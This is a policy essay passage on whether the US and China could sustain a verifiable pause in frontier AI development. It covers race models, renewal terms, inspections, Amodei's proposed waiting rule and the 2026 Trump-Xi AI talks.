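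Paying a follower not to race would be less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. A follower could take a single large payment and race anyway, and a leader making regular payments could stop once it was too far ahead for the follower to catch. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal. In the model, such deals can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

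When winning is very valuable, the deal works only if the gap between the leader and the follower is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little reason to share anything, and a follower that is very close behind may prefer to try to win. As the gap shrinks, a deal could therefore become possible for a while, until the follower no longer has a reason to sign or stay.

Sharing knowledge that helps the follower build more powerful AI would make cheating easier. If diffusion doubled in the earlier example with 60 steps, the follower would catch up with a paused leader in about eight months instead of 12. The leader would therefore have to limit sharing to discoveries, in fields such as medicine or energy, that did little to advance the follower's AI. American policy on chips and distillation is moving away from any such deal.

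### Terms that might last longer

Short renewable terms would give the leader some protection even if inspectors missed a violation. With six-month terms, a follower that starts cheating at the beginning of a term cannot catch up before the leader restarts if catching up takes longer than six months. In Gan's main example, this condition is met for terms that begin up to 18 months into the pause, but not for one that begins at 24 months. A follower could also keep cheating from one term to the next, so the leader should renew only after an inspection thorough enough to find a programme that has been running for months.

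A short agreement protects the follower less than it protects the leader. A leader that cheats is already ahead, so six months of secret progress might be enough to make it dangerous. The follower would need faster inspections or a secure second-strike capability to accept the same risk as the leader.

Renewals should not have a final date that both sides know. Abraham and colleagues explain that if two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, each expects the other to cheat in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning leads them to cheat from the start. Real governments rarely reason this consistently, but they care about their position when an agreement ends.

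An agreement could tighten its rules as computing power grew. With Gan's numbers, the leader would have to detect cheating and restart within 12 months at first, within 8.6 months a year later and within 5.7 months after two years. A fixed limit of ten months would therefore be short enough at the start but too long by the second year.

Limits on the size of training runs would also have to tighten as fast as better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Eventually the limits might stop companies from training useful, harmless systems.

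Slowing the growth of computing power itself would help more. In the simple example, if computing power grew half as fast, the catch-up time would take twice as long to fall to any given level. But AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, so both countries would lose some of the economic benefits of AI under this limit. The follower might also refuse a limit that left it permanently short of chips.

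The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let people keep using today's safe AI but halt dangerous advances until development could continue without catastrophic risks. This condition does not depend on who is ahead, so it could make sense to both states even after the follower overtook the leader. But a state about to lose its lead would have a strong reason to declare that development could safely resume.

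Both sides are also more likely to stay in an agreement if they share the benefits of AI. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states that expect the loser to get nothing will both pause only if they rate the harm of losing control at 0.76 or more. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, the threshold would be 0.23. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. The leading state could, for example, provide computing power for medical research each year rather than hand over chips once.

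Gan suggests that both sides also promise to do the same amount of safety research. In the example, this makes the pause about a third less dangerous and lets it last 25.5 months instead of 18.9. Some safety research could reveal sensitive information or help a rival build more dangerous AI, so *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues for judging each area separately. Gan's proposal requires only that both sides do the research, so inspectors could check the effort without either side sharing all its results.

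### What can inspectors check now?

If governments let them in, inspectors could count chips and audit large data centres, but they would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing. Gan's example requires inspectors to find a hidden programme within about 31 months on average at the start of the pause, and within 15 months once the pause has lasted two years. Gan does not assess whether real inspectors could do this, and assumes they never raise a false alarm.

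In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so inspectors would need to examine systems closely to tell them apart. But AI is also spreading throughout the economy and the armed forces, so these inspections could expose military weaknesses and trade secrets. This is an especially difficult form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control.

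Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Its members might use separate hardware for military systems, mark them with verifiable watermarks or give them distinctive safety rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. The cartel could make limits on particular weapons practical, but it would not stop a company from starting an intelligence recursion with civilian systems. It would also need to admit any newcomer that took the lead, or its standards would soon cover only less advanced AI.

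Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a narrower agreement on superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which governments could keep separate from military computing. Inspectors could then visit without learning much about the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make this harder. If the computing power needed keeps falling quickly, their approach will work best in the first few years.

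The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that limiting AI by agreement is a mistake because AI is not a weapon that inspectors can count. It also argues that China, which is behind, gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. This second objection is strong against an agreement that China could secretly break, but much weaker against a pause that inspectors could enforce, because such a pause would keep China behind.

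### Proposals and talks in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter does not set a limit that the United States or China could break. Better tools for checking chips and training runs would be useful whichever country was ahead, although American politicians might lose interest in them if China took the lead.

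Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This could allow time for safety tests, but it would initially apply only to American companies. In Gan's simulations, a rule that makes researchers use older models lowers the risk that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 68 per cent. But if the follower keeps racing, the total risk rises from 80 to 87 per cent. The rule slows the leader most when AI is already very powerful, which gives the follower time to draw closer with less safe systems.

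These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about safety, and Gan does not test Amodei's exact rule. Still, the timing of a delay seems to matter as much as its length. In the same simulations, a leader that pauses for a year at the start to do safety research cuts the total risk to 29 per cent. If the follower pauses too, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27 per cent. An agreement is most valuable for a longer pause, because a leader that stopped alone for more than a year would lose its lead.

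A modest delay would not necessarily end the leader's lead. In the example with 60 steps, the leader could slow from ten steps a month to three and stay ahead, because the follower makes only two steps a month through its own research. But the gap would shrink towards seven or eight steps, and if the leader then stopped, the follower could catch up in about three months. A follower with stronger research of its own could overtake the leader.

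If China overtook the United States, the American waiting rule would slow only the country that was behind, and Congress would face great pressure to repeal it. The rule would be more likely to survive if China had accepted the same wait while it was still behind, but China has little reason to do so unless it believes that American companies are complying.

Talks between the US and Chinese governments have produced less detail. Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI earlier in the year but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, their governments held a first formal dialogue on AI while Trump was still publicly rejecting such limits (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The two leaders then agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree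 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

At their Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported, but no written statement from the summit included that commitment.

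The United States tightened its limits on chip exports just before the summit, which gave China a reason to doubt that it wanted to slow down. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's access to chips gives the leading country more time to respond to cheating, which should make that country more willing to pause. But the follower would have to accept a pause that preserved a gap its rival had just widened.

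An incident channel could survive a change in which country leads in AI, because both countries would want to hear quickly about an AI system that had escaped control or attacked a network by mistake. It would also require very little of them. Nobody can say the same of the "minimum guardrails" until the two governments decide what the guardrails forbid and how inspectors would check compliance.
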